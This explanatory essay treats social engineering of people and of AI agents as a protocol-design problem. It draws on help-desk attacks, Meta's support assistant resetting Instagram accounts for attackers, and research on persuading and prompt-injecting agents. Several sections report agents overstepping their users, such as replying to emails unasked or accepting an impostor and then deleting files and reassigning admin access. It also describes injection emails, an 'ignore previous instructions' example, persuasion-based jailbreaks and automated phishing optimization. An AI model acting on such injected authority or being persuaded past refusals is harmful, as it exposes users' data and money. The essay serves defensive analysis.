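# Social engineering of AI agents, and of people through AI, as a protocol design problem

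## What it means to treat social engineering as a protocol problem

Social engineering is deceiving a person or an AI agent into taking an action or giving up information without the authority to do so. It can be very low-tech. In an example from the encyclopedia article *Social engineering (security)*, an attacker walks into an office and pins up an official-looking notice with a new telephone number for the help desk. When employees call it, the attacker asks for their IDs and passwords. A pretext is the false identity and story that make such a request look routine, such as a caller's claim that she started on Monday, has a client waiting and cannot log in.

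The definitions in NIST's glossary entry *social engineering*, from the US standards agency, concern tricking "someone" or "an individual", which made sense when only people could be talked into things. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can call tools, so that it can send an email, pay a bill or change an account on someone's behalf. Visa and Mastercard already have schemes meant to let agents make payments for users, as He, Han and colleagues note in *SEA* (2026), a set of tests of how agents respond to fraudsters. The person or organisation on whose authority an employee or agent acts is the principal. A purchasing clerk's principal is the firm, and the principal of an assistant that books train tickets is the traveller. (Cryptographers use the same word for any party to a protocol, card readers included.)

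In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Fortune (2025) describes a web page with commands invisible to people that tell a visiting agent to share its user's emails or drain a bank account.

Sources disagree about how far prompt injection and social engineering are the same thing. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, treats them as overlapping. For example, a false report that the user has approved an action, with an instruction for the agent to proceed, is both. He et al. treat them as separate, and their results suggest that the distinction is useful. When they added blunt injected commands to the same fraudulent conversations, in Chinese, the attacker's success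 rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 18.1% to 68.8%. Against Opus-4.6 it fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, so the crude commands seem to have made the attack easier for that model to detect.

In practice attackers mix the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that opens with pleasantries, mentions "last Thursday's sync" and lists plausible tasks for a restructuring. Further down, the attacker claims that any AI assistant processing the email is fully authorized to retrieve employee profiles, and asks it to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

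### Three situations

An attacker may deceive a person directly, as with the notice on the wall or an impostor who talks a help desk into resetting an account.

An attacker may instead deceive an AI agent. In He et al.'s definition, the attacker knows some facts about the user and can send the agent messages from outside over many turns, but cannot alter the agent's standing instructions or the output of its tools. The attack succeeds if and only if the exchange ends in a loss of money or a leak of sensitive information, regardless of how gullible the agent sounds. In a typical script, the attacker poses as someone the user trusts, asks for $50 for parking, and works up to a $3,000 deposit for surgery.

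An attacker may also deceive a person through AI. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes agents that gather a target's personal details and use them to write phishing emails (messages that imitate a trusted sender). It also describes voice agents that can carry out common frauds, including logging into a bank account and completing a two-step identity check. Fraud was automated before language models, but the models now let people with no expertise run it, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

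The victims and tools differ, but in each case someone sends a request and someone or something else decides whether to act on it. Engineers have a well-developed way of studying such exchanges.

### Protocols, and the people left out of them

A protocol is the sequence of messages and checks by which parties decide whether to act on a request. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives an example that involves no computer: ordering wine in a restaurant. Each step guards against something that could go wrong. The waiter hands the host the menu, so the guests do not see the prices. The host inspects the label and seal, which guards against a refilled bottle. He then tastes the wine, so he cannot reasonably complain later that it was off.

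A technical example from the same chapter is the button that raises the barrier in a parking garage. In the standard notation it reads:

T → G: T, {T, N}K

The token T sends the garage G its own name, followed by a package encrypted under the token's key K. The package contains the name again and a number N that is used only once. The garage looks up the key, decrypts the package, and checks that the name matches and that it has not received N before. The check on N stops a thief from recording the signal and replaying it later.

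When a protocol leaves out a check, an attacker can usually exploit the omission. One early prepayment electricity meter, widely used in South Africa, checked only that each code differed from the one just before it. A customer could buy two cheap codes, A and B, and enter them alternately for as long as he liked, without breaking the encryption. Treating social engineering as a protocol problem means asking which check was missing and where it should have gone.

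Classical analysis, however, had little place for people except as assumptions. Anderson points out that when a system asks for a password, its designers implicitly assume that the user can type it into the right machine. That was reasonable when terminals were wired to the wall, but it is much less obvious on the web. Protocol papers traditionally name their parties Alice and Bob, and specialists had got used to adding that these are really programs. Bruce Christianson, in *Security Protocols* (2009), the proceedings of a workshop on "putting the human back in the protocol", observed that users who take part in a protocol end up as its weak link, and that specialists usually blame this on humans being untrustworthy, unreliable and unable to do cryptography in their heads.

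Christianson thought that verdict needed another look. He argued that the person is very often the only part of the system with any real idea of what should and shouldn't be happening. A pop-up for accepting a certificate puts the question in the engineer's terms, and people are bad at that sort of abstract logic but much better at noticing whether someone is being cheated.

The most useful step was Carl Ellison's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007), which extended the network protocol to include people as nodes alongside computers. The links between nodes then include screens, conversations and the handing over of physical objects that carry data. Ellison called this extended protocol a ceremony, a term he credited to Jesse Walker. Engineers call whatever happens outside a protocol's messages "out-of-band", and had generally treated it as someone else's responsibility. In a ceremony, it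 is part of the design and can be analyzed in the same ways as the rest.

A protocol for resetting passwords takes the help desk's number as given, while the ceremony includes the step in which employees learn that number. Here they learn it from the notice on the office wall, and that step has no check on it, since anybody can pin up a sheet of paper.

Ellison drew an uncomfortable conclusion, that "some secure protocols imply ceremonies that cannot be made secure". He had put it more bluntly in a short talk at a cryptography conference in 2005, which Hughes (2005) reported to a mailing list: design a great protocol, prove it secure, add a user, and it is insecure. The talk concerned SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections. SSL can establish that a browser is connected to the holder of a certificate for a particular web address. It cannot establish that this is the address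 the user had in mind. A thief who registers a lookalike name can get a perfectly genuine certificate for it, and every cryptographic check will pass. The remaining check, reading the address closely every time, falls to a person who mostly will not do it. If a design depends on that, telling users to be careful does not repair it, and the protocol itself has to change. (For people working through a compromised computer, researchers have since proved a formal theorem about what is possible.)

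### Who is asking, what supports the claim, and is this permitted?

A ceremony diagram shows where checks could go, but not what they should establish. Boots, who studies agents that deal with other agents, separates three questions that are often mixed together in one message: who is communicating, what evidence supports the claims, and whether the principal has allowed this particular action. Authentication covers identity and authorization covers permission, but neither can substitute for the other or for evidence.

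A caller might tell a company's help desk that she is Dana Reyes from accounts, has lost her phone, and needs her password reset before a five o'clock payment run.

The clerk needs to know who is asking. The caller gives an employee number and her manager's name, which shows only that she knows them. Calling the number the company already has for Dana would be a better check, but the story about the lost phone rules that out. Good pretexts often include a detail that both wins sympathy and prevents a check.

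Whether a claim is supported is a separate question from who is making it. A clerk who feels sure it is Dana will tend to believe the rest, but there could be a record of both the lost phone and the five o'clock deadline. Dana may have reported the phone missing, and her manager would know about a payment run.

Whether an action is permitted depends only on the company's rules, not on anything the caller says. If clerks may not reset finance accounts over the telephone, they may not do so even when the caller really is Dana and really has a deadline.

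Any of these can fail while the others hold. A thief who stole the phone is telling the truth about its loss but lying about her name. Dana might be honest about everything and still ask the clerk to reset a colleague's account, which she has no authority to do. Checking only identity, however thoroughly, would catch the thief but allow Dana's request.

Handling identity and evidence correctly does not guarantee that an AI agent will act only with permission. In one group of Boots's tests, trusted software authenticated every peer that contacted the agent and showed the agent where each report had come from. In 61 of 80 attacks, the agent still requested an action its user had not approved, although it never marked an unsupported claim as verified. Boots tested only one small model, Qwen3-4B, on two fictional briefing tasks, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger agents.

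The source of the answers also matters. Boots keeps the records of identity, evidence and permission outside anything the other party says. The sender of the restructuring email instead wrote the answer to the permission question into the message. An agent that relies on that answer has not checked permission, however carefully it read the email.

### The objection that people and models do not follow rules

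A garage barrier responds to the same signal in the same way every time, but a clerk who refuses a caller at ten in the morning may relent at a quarter to five, and a language model may respond differently to two wordings of one request. So one might object that a protocol diagram that includes clerks and AI agents looks like a proof but doesn't prove anything.

Ellison conceded the premise, writing that the major work still to be done was to model the memory, the state machines (what a node does next, given what has happened so far) and the processing of the human nodes. He thought experimental psychologists or cognitive scientists should do the definitive research. On this view, designers study how people behave and design around it, much as an engineer designs around the strength of a material. Others have since worked on formal models. In *Nothing is Out-of-Band*, Fila and Radomirovic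 (2024) modelled a short voting ceremony in Tamarin, a program for checking protocols. In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) apply rules that turn the steps a ceremony prescribes for people into mistakes, to find out which mistakes break security while the machines work normally.

One of Ellison's readers, commenting on the Shostack + Friends Blog (2007), objected that handing the question to psychologists treats behaviour as individual when it is largely social. That criticism seems fair. IEEE's topic page *Social Engineering (security)* attributes susceptibility to workload, clarity of roles and the culture around reporting, and not simply to intelligence or education. But an organisation can observe and change these working conditions, so the criticism adds to what has to be measured without refuting Ellison's answer.

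Researchers have begun to measure how often social engineering works on AI agents. Across the eleven models that He and colleagues tested on Chinese-language tasks, without extra safety instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Even the lowest rate is not very reassuring, because attackers can try again. If each of ten attempts had an independent 16.9% chance, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.831¹⁰, or about 84%. Real attempts are not independent (an agent that refuses a story once may well refuse it every time), so this is only a rough guide. According to Fortune, OpenAI has written that prompt injection, like scams on the web, will probably never be fully solved.

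A designer who accepts such numbers will stop relying on the clerk or the model to get every decision right. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it uses software to cap the refunds. The cap is a deterministic check, meaning a rule that ordinary software enforces the same way however persuasive a message is. OpenAI reports that systems built this way are effective but gives no figures. Firms have long done something similar with people, such as requiring two signatures on a wire transfer so that deceiving one employee is not enough.

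Language models are easier to study than clerks in one respect, because a tester can put the same request to the same model a thousand times. An attacker with access to the model can rehearse in the same way. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the tester's figures go out of date quickly.

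## How help desks, human and automated, are talked into resetting accounts

A help desk resets passwords for people who cannot log in. These people have lost the usual proof of who they are, so the clerk has to accept some other proof. An attacker who can supply that proof does not need the password, so a longer password does not prevent the attack.

The best detailed public description of how criminals exploit this is *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory by the FBI, CISA and their counterparts in Canada, Australia and Britain, updated in July 2025. Scattered Spider is a group that breaks into large companies, steals their data, sometimes encrypts their systems, and demands payment. In one of its methods, a member poses as the company's IT staff and asks an employee for a password or a one-time code. The 2025 update added the reverse, in which the caller poses as an employee and targets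 the help desk. The help desk is a more valuable target than a single employee because a clerk can reset almost anyone's account.

### A help desk attack, step by step

Well before asking for a reset, the group searches business websites to find out what particular employees do, and looks for people whose accounts have wide access. It adds personal details from social media, leaked databases and commercial intelligence services, and sometimes buys employees' or contractors' passwords on criminal marketplaces.

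The attacker then makes several phone calls, at first only to learn what the help desk requires before it will reset a password. Next, he calls employees and help desks again to collect those details for the employee he has chosen. Each call seems unremarkable on its own, because a clerk who explains the reset procedure to a puzzled colleague is doing his job. By the last call, the attacker knows what the help desk will ask and how to answer.

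On that call he poses as the employee and asks the clerk to reset the password, move the account's multi-factor authentication (MFA) to a device he controls, or both. MFA requires something besides the password at login, usually a code or an approval on the owner's phone. Moving it is the more damaging request, because MFA would otherwise still protect the account after he had the password.

The attacker then logs in, registers his own MFA devices and installs remote-management software so that he can come back. From then on he passes every technical check, because he has both the password and the second factor that the company's systems require. Many companies use single sign-on, in which one login opens most of their systems, so a single reset can expose email, files and source code.

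Members of the group also search the company's email, Slack and Teams for signs that anyone has noticed them, and they frequently join the calls where security staff plan the response. They sometimes create new user accounts and back them with fake social media profiles, so a colleague who looks up an unfamiliar name will find a profile that appears to confirm it.

The weak point in the sequence is the clerk's identity check, which shows only what the caller knows, as with the caller claiming to be Dana Reyes. Nothing alerts the real employee before she loses her account. A call to the number on her record might have done so, although attackers can take over phone numbers too.

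### Login prompts and stolen phone numbers

An attacker who already has a password may try to get past MFA without involving the help desk. In push bombing, he tries to log in repeatedly, and each attempt sends the owner's phone a prompt to accept the login. Eventually the owner presses "Accept", perhaps by mistake or just to make the prompts stop.

Suppose an employee has a 2% chance of accepting any one prompt. By the same rough arithmetic as for repeated attacks on an AI agent, the chance that he accepts at least one of 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The true figure may be higher, since a person whose phone has been buzzing since two in the morning may be more likely to accept the fortieth prompt than the first. The design doesn't limit attempts or link each prompt to a login the employee started, so he has to remember every time whether he started one.

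In a SIM swap, the attacker persuades a mobile carrier to transfer the victim's phone number to a SIM card the attacker holds. The attacker then receives calls and codes meant for the victim. The carrier's staff are in effect a second help desk, and a company that sends login codes by text message relies on their checks without knowing what they are. If those checks are poor, an attacker can take over an account even when the company's own reset procedure is excellent.

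The FBI and CISA recommend countering both techniques with MFA based on public-key certificates or on FIDO/WebAuthn, the standards behind passkeys and security keys. With these, the owner's device has to take part in the login, so there is no stray prompt for the owner to accept and no code for an attacker to redirect.

Security keys do not protect an account from a help desk call if the clerk can enrol a new key for a caller who reports losing the old one. The agencies' advisory covers remote-access software, backups, passwords and network segmentation in some detail. For the call itself, it recommends training employees against phone fraud and watching for risky logins, and it refers readers to a British post for further advice. It gives clerks no procedure for verifying a caller's identity, which is an odd omission in an advisory about a group that targets help desks.

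### Clorox's help desk

The agencies draw on many investigations and do not recount any single call. They cite reporting on the group's 2023 attack on MGM Resorts and mention press speculation about British targets in May 2025, but describe neither. A lawsuit filed in July 2025 by Clorox, a maker of cleaning products, gives much more detail about the conversation between an attacker and a clerk.

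Clorox is suing Cognizant, the IT services company that ran its help desk from 2013, over a cyberattack in August 2023. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) attributes the attack to Scattered Spider. Clorox alleges that the attacker called the help desk and asked for passwords, and its lawyers wrote in the complaint that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy or sophisticated hacking techniques".

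Clorox's complaint includes three partial call transcripts. In them, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), the caller asks for password resets and the support staff comply without verifying his identity. In one call, he says he can't connect because he has no password, and the clerk offers to provide one. The complaint also accuses the clerks of resetting MFA without checking identity, according to CISO2CISO. Clorox is seeking $380 million, including $49 million for direct remediation, CPO Magazine reported.

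Clorox had a procedure for resets, according to Cognitive Business News's summary of the filing. Clerks were to guide the employee to a self-service password tool, or confirm the manager's name and the user ID before resetting anything. After a reset, they had to email confirmation to the employee and the manager.

If Clorox's allegations are right, the help desk had a written procedure for checking callers' identity but did not follow it on the calls. Following it would have stopped an unprepared caller, but might not have stopped one who had prepared in the way the agencies describe and had the manager's name and the user ID ready. The confirmation email to the employee could easily have gone to a mailbox the attacker could open by then. The email to the manager is the best part of the design, because the manager is outside the attacker's control and can ask the employee whether she called.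 But it arrives after the reset, so it can shorten an intrusion but not prevent one.

Cognizant rejects the accusation, saying that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own cybersecurity was inept. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge threw out a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit proceed. The ruling did not decide whether the clerks broke the procedure. The employees worked for Clorox and the clerks for Cognizant, and the dispute over scope shows why two companies that share a protocol both need to know exactly who performs each check.

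### Meta's support assistant

Meta replaced the clerk with an AI agent. It previewed a support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in December 2025 and announced a global rollout in March 2026 (Meta, 2026). The announcement promised help "from start to finish", typically with a response in under five seconds. It listed password resets among the actions the assistant could take, and Meta's product page, *Customer support*, also lists changing a user's contact information. In selected cases in the United States and Canada, Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in.

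Instagram users needed a faster way to recover locked accounts. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) said recovery could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system.

The attack was short. Krebs on Security, a security news site, pieced together the steps from a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted on the messaging service Telegram:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else, to seem to be in or near the account owner's usual town.
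2. He requested a password reset for the account and chose to chat with the assistant.
3. He asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which was his own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let him set a new password.

The VPN suggests that location was the main evidence of identity the attacker had to supply. As Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) pointed out, Meta had written in December that its systems were better than ever at recognising a user's familiar devices and locations. Location can help spot an unusual login by a careless thief, but it is very weak proof of ownership because a VPN customer can pick a city from a menu.

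According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April 2026 and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Engadget, citing the technology news site 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March.

By the last weekend of May, the instructions were circulating widely. Attackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images and messages. They also took short account names, which collectors prize, with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also named the cosmetics retailer Sephora as a likely victim. People who had lost accounts told 404 Media they could not escalate the problem to a human.

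On 1 June Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, announced that the company had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Android Authority reported that some users also claimed Meta had removed only the visible route to the flaw and left the code behind it in place. But Meta later said that it had shut down the tool on the day it identified the attacks. Some of the late reports may have come from people who had lost their accounts earlier, though the public record is unclear.

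### Meta's notification and the fix

On 5 June Meta began explaining itself to state authorities. In the letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the company stated that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Because of the bug, the system did not properly verify that the email address the requester supplied matched the address on the account. When somebody gave an unfamiliar address, the system should have rejected the request, and instead it sent a password reset link there. (The hackers' video showed a code, where Meta described a link. In both versions the requester chose where the proof of ownership would go.)

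The Maine filing reports a total of 20,225 people affected, an average of about 450 a day over the 45 days, though it does not show how the attacks were spread over that period. In the Nebraska letter, Meta counted 37 users in the state whose passwords the tool had reset, who did not have two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had likely accessed. Meta called this figure an upper bound because the real owners may have made some of the logins. If it compiled the national total the same way, 20,225 is also an upper bound on the number of stolen accounts.

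An intruder could have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth. On 12 June, Meta warned users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that connected Facebook and Threads accounts might also have been exposed.

Meta's immediate response was to turn off the assistant's recovery tool, cancel the unused reset links that the flawed path had produced, and put every potentially affected account behind a checkpoint that required authentication. It told the users concerned to reset their passwords again through verified channels. Before bringing the tool back, it committed to comparing the supplied email address with the existing account information before any reset could begin. It also started a review of similar recovery systems across its platforms. In the notice of 12 June, it reported that it had fixed the bug.

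Reports conflicted over whether the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication (Meta's term for MFA with two steps). In *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, Tangermann (2026) wrote on 1 June that changing the email address let the hackers complete the second step. But according to Meta's letter, an attacker who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

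The same letter helps explain the confusion. The flawed path could also reset the password on an account with MFA, so an owner whose old password stopped working might conclude that someone had taken the account. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to distinguish password resets from takeovers. Meta has an interest in making the damage look small, but the hackers, who had reason to exaggerate, also admitted that the method failed on accounts with MFA.

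Android Authority reported that Jane Manchun Wong, a well-known researcher of unreleased app features, claimed to have lost a secondary account even though it had two-factor authentication. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) describes attackers getting past additional security by making deepfake videos of their targets from Instagram pictures. Either case could involve a different weakness from the one in Meta's letter, so neither is good evidence that the email flaw alone bypassed two-factor authentication.

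### What a code sent to an email address proves

The flaw is easier to see in the notation used earlier for the garage barrier. Let R be the requester, M Meta, a the account, e the email address already on record for it, and N a code that works once. A sound reset goes like this:

R → M: a

M → e: N

R → M: N

When the code N comes back, Meta can conclude only that the requester can read mail sent to e. To conclude that the requester owns the account, Meta must also know that e belongs to the account's owner. It has that fact in its records from before this request began.

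In the attack, the requester supplied an address of his own, x:

R → M: a, x

M → x: N

R → M: N

The requester returns the code as before, which again proves only that he can read mail at x. That was never in doubt, but nothing except his word connects x with the account.

Websites properly use the same exchange when somebody opens a new account. That person claims only to control the address, and a returned code is good evidence of that. The mistake is to accept the code as evidence for the much larger claim that an existing account belongs to them. This resembles the case of the notice on the office wall, where employees correctly dialled the number given for the help desk, but the attacker had chosen that number.

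In a SIM swap, the service correctly sends its code to the number on record, but the carrier has transferred that number to someone else, so it no longer identifies the owner. In the Instagram attack, by contrast, the attacker could redirect the email but not a text message. Krebs on Security noted that even a code sent by text would probably have been enough to block the login.

Ordinary software can make the missing comparison (is x the same as e?) in a single line. But that check would also reject honest users who have lost access to their old mailbox, who are among the people most likely to need support. A code sent to their new mailbox can't prove they own the account, for the reason above, so they need some other evidence that predates the request. Finding that evidence is the hard part of account recovery, and a friendlier conversation doesn't make it easier.

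### Was the assistant persuaded?

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. Whittaker (2026) likewise wrote in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that hackers had repeatedly tricked Meta's chatbot. On this view, the attackers socially engineered the chatbot, and Meta needs one that is harder to trick.

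Others saw an ordinary security failure that happened to involve a chatbot. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for letting a chatbot skip the entire recovery process. Malwarebytes called it a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that uses its authority at the request of someone who lacks that authority. The assistant could change accounts but had no way to verify that it was talking to the owner.

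The evidence favours this second reading. The steps that the hackers published involved very little persuasion, since the attacker only made a request and supplied an email address. If Meta had put the same code behind a plain web form, an attacker could have received the reset link by typing in his own address, with no persuasion at all. A stricter model in front of the unrepaired code would have refused some attackers and let others through. Comparing the supplied address with the one on the account would have stopped all of them, however the model handled the conversation, and Meta's repair was to this check.

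Meta's account of the bug, the only detailed one, may be biased, because a company promoting AI support might prefer to blame something other than the AI. "Functioned as intended" is also a generous description of a tool that accepted a new address from a stranger and passed it along.

The chat interface may also have contributed. A typical reset form sends its link to the address on record and has no box for another one, so a user cannot easily ask for the link to go elsewhere. In a chat, a user can ask for that, and the request can reach code that nobody tested for it. This is a guess about Meta's design, but it would explain how such a basic flaw got into a product of that size.

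A human clerk might have hesitated before attaching a new email address to the Obama White House account, which had not posted since 2017. If the complaint is accurate, the clerks in the Clorox transcripts did not hesitate, and they had a written procedure, which the assistant lacked. A clerk can skip a required check, while software will not skip one merely because a caller sounds plausible. But if the software's designers forgot a check, it is missing from every conversation. An attacker who gets past one careless clerk has to try again with the next, whereas anyone who knew the steps on Instagram could repeat them on thousands of accounts.

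### Techniques and the checks they get past

Urgency and rank do not play much part in these cases, and the agencies do not discuss urgency in their advisory. Both are still common in pretexts, and they affect different checks. Urgency makes waiting seem riskier, so it can weaken any check that takes time. A clerk who would normally call back may not do so when a payment run is twenty minutes away. An appeal to authority can weaken the check on permission, as with the restructuring email's claim that the assistant was fully authorized.

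| Technique | Example | The check it gets past |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | A caller gives an employee's user ID and manager's name | Questions that test what the caller knows and treat the answers as proof of who he is |
| Urgency | A caller needs a reset before a payment deadline | Any check that takes time, such as a callback or a second approval |
| Appeal to authority | A message claims that management has already approved the action | The check of permission, if the clerk or agent relies on the message instead of a separate record |
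| Small first request | Early calls ask only how the help desk handles resets | Checks that judge each request alone, with nobody connecting it to the calls before |
| Wearing down | An attacker sends login prompts until the owner accepts one | An approval step with no limit on attempts and no link to a login the owner started |
| Taking over the recovery channel | A carrier moves the victim's number to a new SIM, or a service sends a reset link to an address the requester supplied | A code or link that proves control of a phone number or mailbox, without proof that it still belongs to the account's owner |

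## How persuasion and false authority work on AI agents

The attackers on Instagram barely had to persuade Meta's assistant of anything. But many agents do have to judge whether to believe a message, and they often judge badly. Some of the tactics that work on them are also used to defraud people.

### Why an agent can be deceived at all

A language model receives everything as one stream of text: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever email or web page the agent has just opened. The model predicts what text should come next from all of it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, a much older flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this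 by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run a name as a command.

Language models have no equivalent fix. If a job applicant hides a line in his CV telling the screening software to approve him, the model processes it the same way as the recruiter's instructions. Developers label text by its source, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking mostly from the text's style.

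Even a perfect separation of commands from data would not protect an agent from lies. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. The agent should process the refund only if the approval is real, but an honest email and a dishonest one may be identical word for word. The paper argues informally that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. This argument depends on the agent having only the message to go on. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's own records, the two cases are no longer identical.

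They also tested how well agents keep to what a user has asked for, using 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, for instance under company policy, while the other just mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent should have sent nothing. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. The false claim made a small difference, but the bigger problem was that the agent replied to about half the emails without one.

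### What an employee has that an agent lacks

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, opens with a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because people have instincts about what is normal and what is risky, and they remember who has treated them well or badly. The worker also has workplace procedures to follow and a manager to ask.

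People also stop and reconsider when something feels off, a response that Schneier on Security calls an "interruption reflex". Models are trained to give an answer rather than admit ignorance, so they tend to decide by themselves when a worker might ask the boss.

These human defences are far from perfect. The same essay describes a man who phoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, claimed to be a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. The essay's conclusion that current models are "far more gullible than people" rests largely on anecdotes, although a direct comparison described below gives it some support.

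The point about memory has better support. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, describes two weeks in which researchers attacked working agents. One researcher repeatedly asked an agent on the chat service Discord for sensitive information about other users. The agent identified the requests as suspicious and refused to deal with the researcher again. The researcher then took the owner's display name and opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on how people approve agents' actions, reports that the agent then deleted its own memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted a scam email, but they checked with the owner by asking the owner's account, which might have been hijacked,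 to confirm that it was genuine.

An attacker who can start over can also learn from each failure. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six email agents on phishing messages from old public collections, and the agents caught every one. They then had a language model repeatedly revise its instructions for writing phishing emails, keeping a revision only if it worked better on the target agent. They excluded blunt injected commands. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missing phishing with obeying it, Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 with the initial instructions to 0.95 with the revised ones. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed fairly little.

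Tan and colleagues tested nine agents and found that four recognised fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%. Complying meant choosing an unsafe action or drafting an unsafe reply, though nothing was actually sent. The agents judged each email separately, whereas an employee who received dozens of odd requests in a week might have told someone.

### Seven principles of persuasion

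The psychologist Robert Cialdini is known for grouping the ways people influence each other under seven principles. He also co-wrote *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026, in PNAS), which reports the largest controlled test of whether the same principles work on language models.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make regulated drugs, a request that models often refuse. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that did not but was similar in length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two kinds of prompt, for a total of 126,000. A language model graded the answers, and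 its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

Across all the conversations, the principles raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Why it works on people | Compliance with the control prompt | Compliance with the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | They defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | They try to act consistently with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% |
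| Liking | They cooperate with those who praise or resemble them | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | They feel obliged to return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | They value what may soon be gone | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | They copy what others like them do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | They favour family and other members of their group | 23% | 45% |

Every principle raised compliance in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because effect sizes depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The control rates are also not typical, because the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, since a principle can't raise a rate that is already 100%.

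Reasoning seems to help models resist persuasion somewhat. In a preliminary study of GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning, the same principles raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, although some of those requests were milder. The newer models' reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them.

Meincke and colleagues do not know exactly why persuasion works on models. They suspect it works because models learn from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and because developers then train the models further on ratings that reward cooperative answers. This explanation does not require a model to feel flattered or obliged, and Boots (2026) gives the same caution about agents in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*.

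In the experiment, the user made the request himself and the model only had to write an answer, whereas a defrauded agent acts against its own user at a stranger's request. The experiment is therefore good evidence that social cues influence models, but weaker evidence of how often a thief would succeed.

Appeals to authority may have a smaller effect than their reputation suggests. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models about 10 million multiple-choice medical decisions, using forms of pressure from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Without any safety reminder, the models chose a harmful option 14.3% of the time under no pressure and 16.0% when a superior gave the order. That increase of under two percentage points was the largest for any of the six kinds of pressure. Authority added about four points in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's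 emails and ten in the drug requests. In all three experiments, the models complied fairly often without any appeal to authority.

### Prompt injection that reads like office mail

Early prompt injections could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include instructions for any AI agent that visited it, and models often followed them. OpenAI reports that attackers added social engineering as models improved, and that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than plain commands. OpenAI bases this on its own experience and gives no counts.

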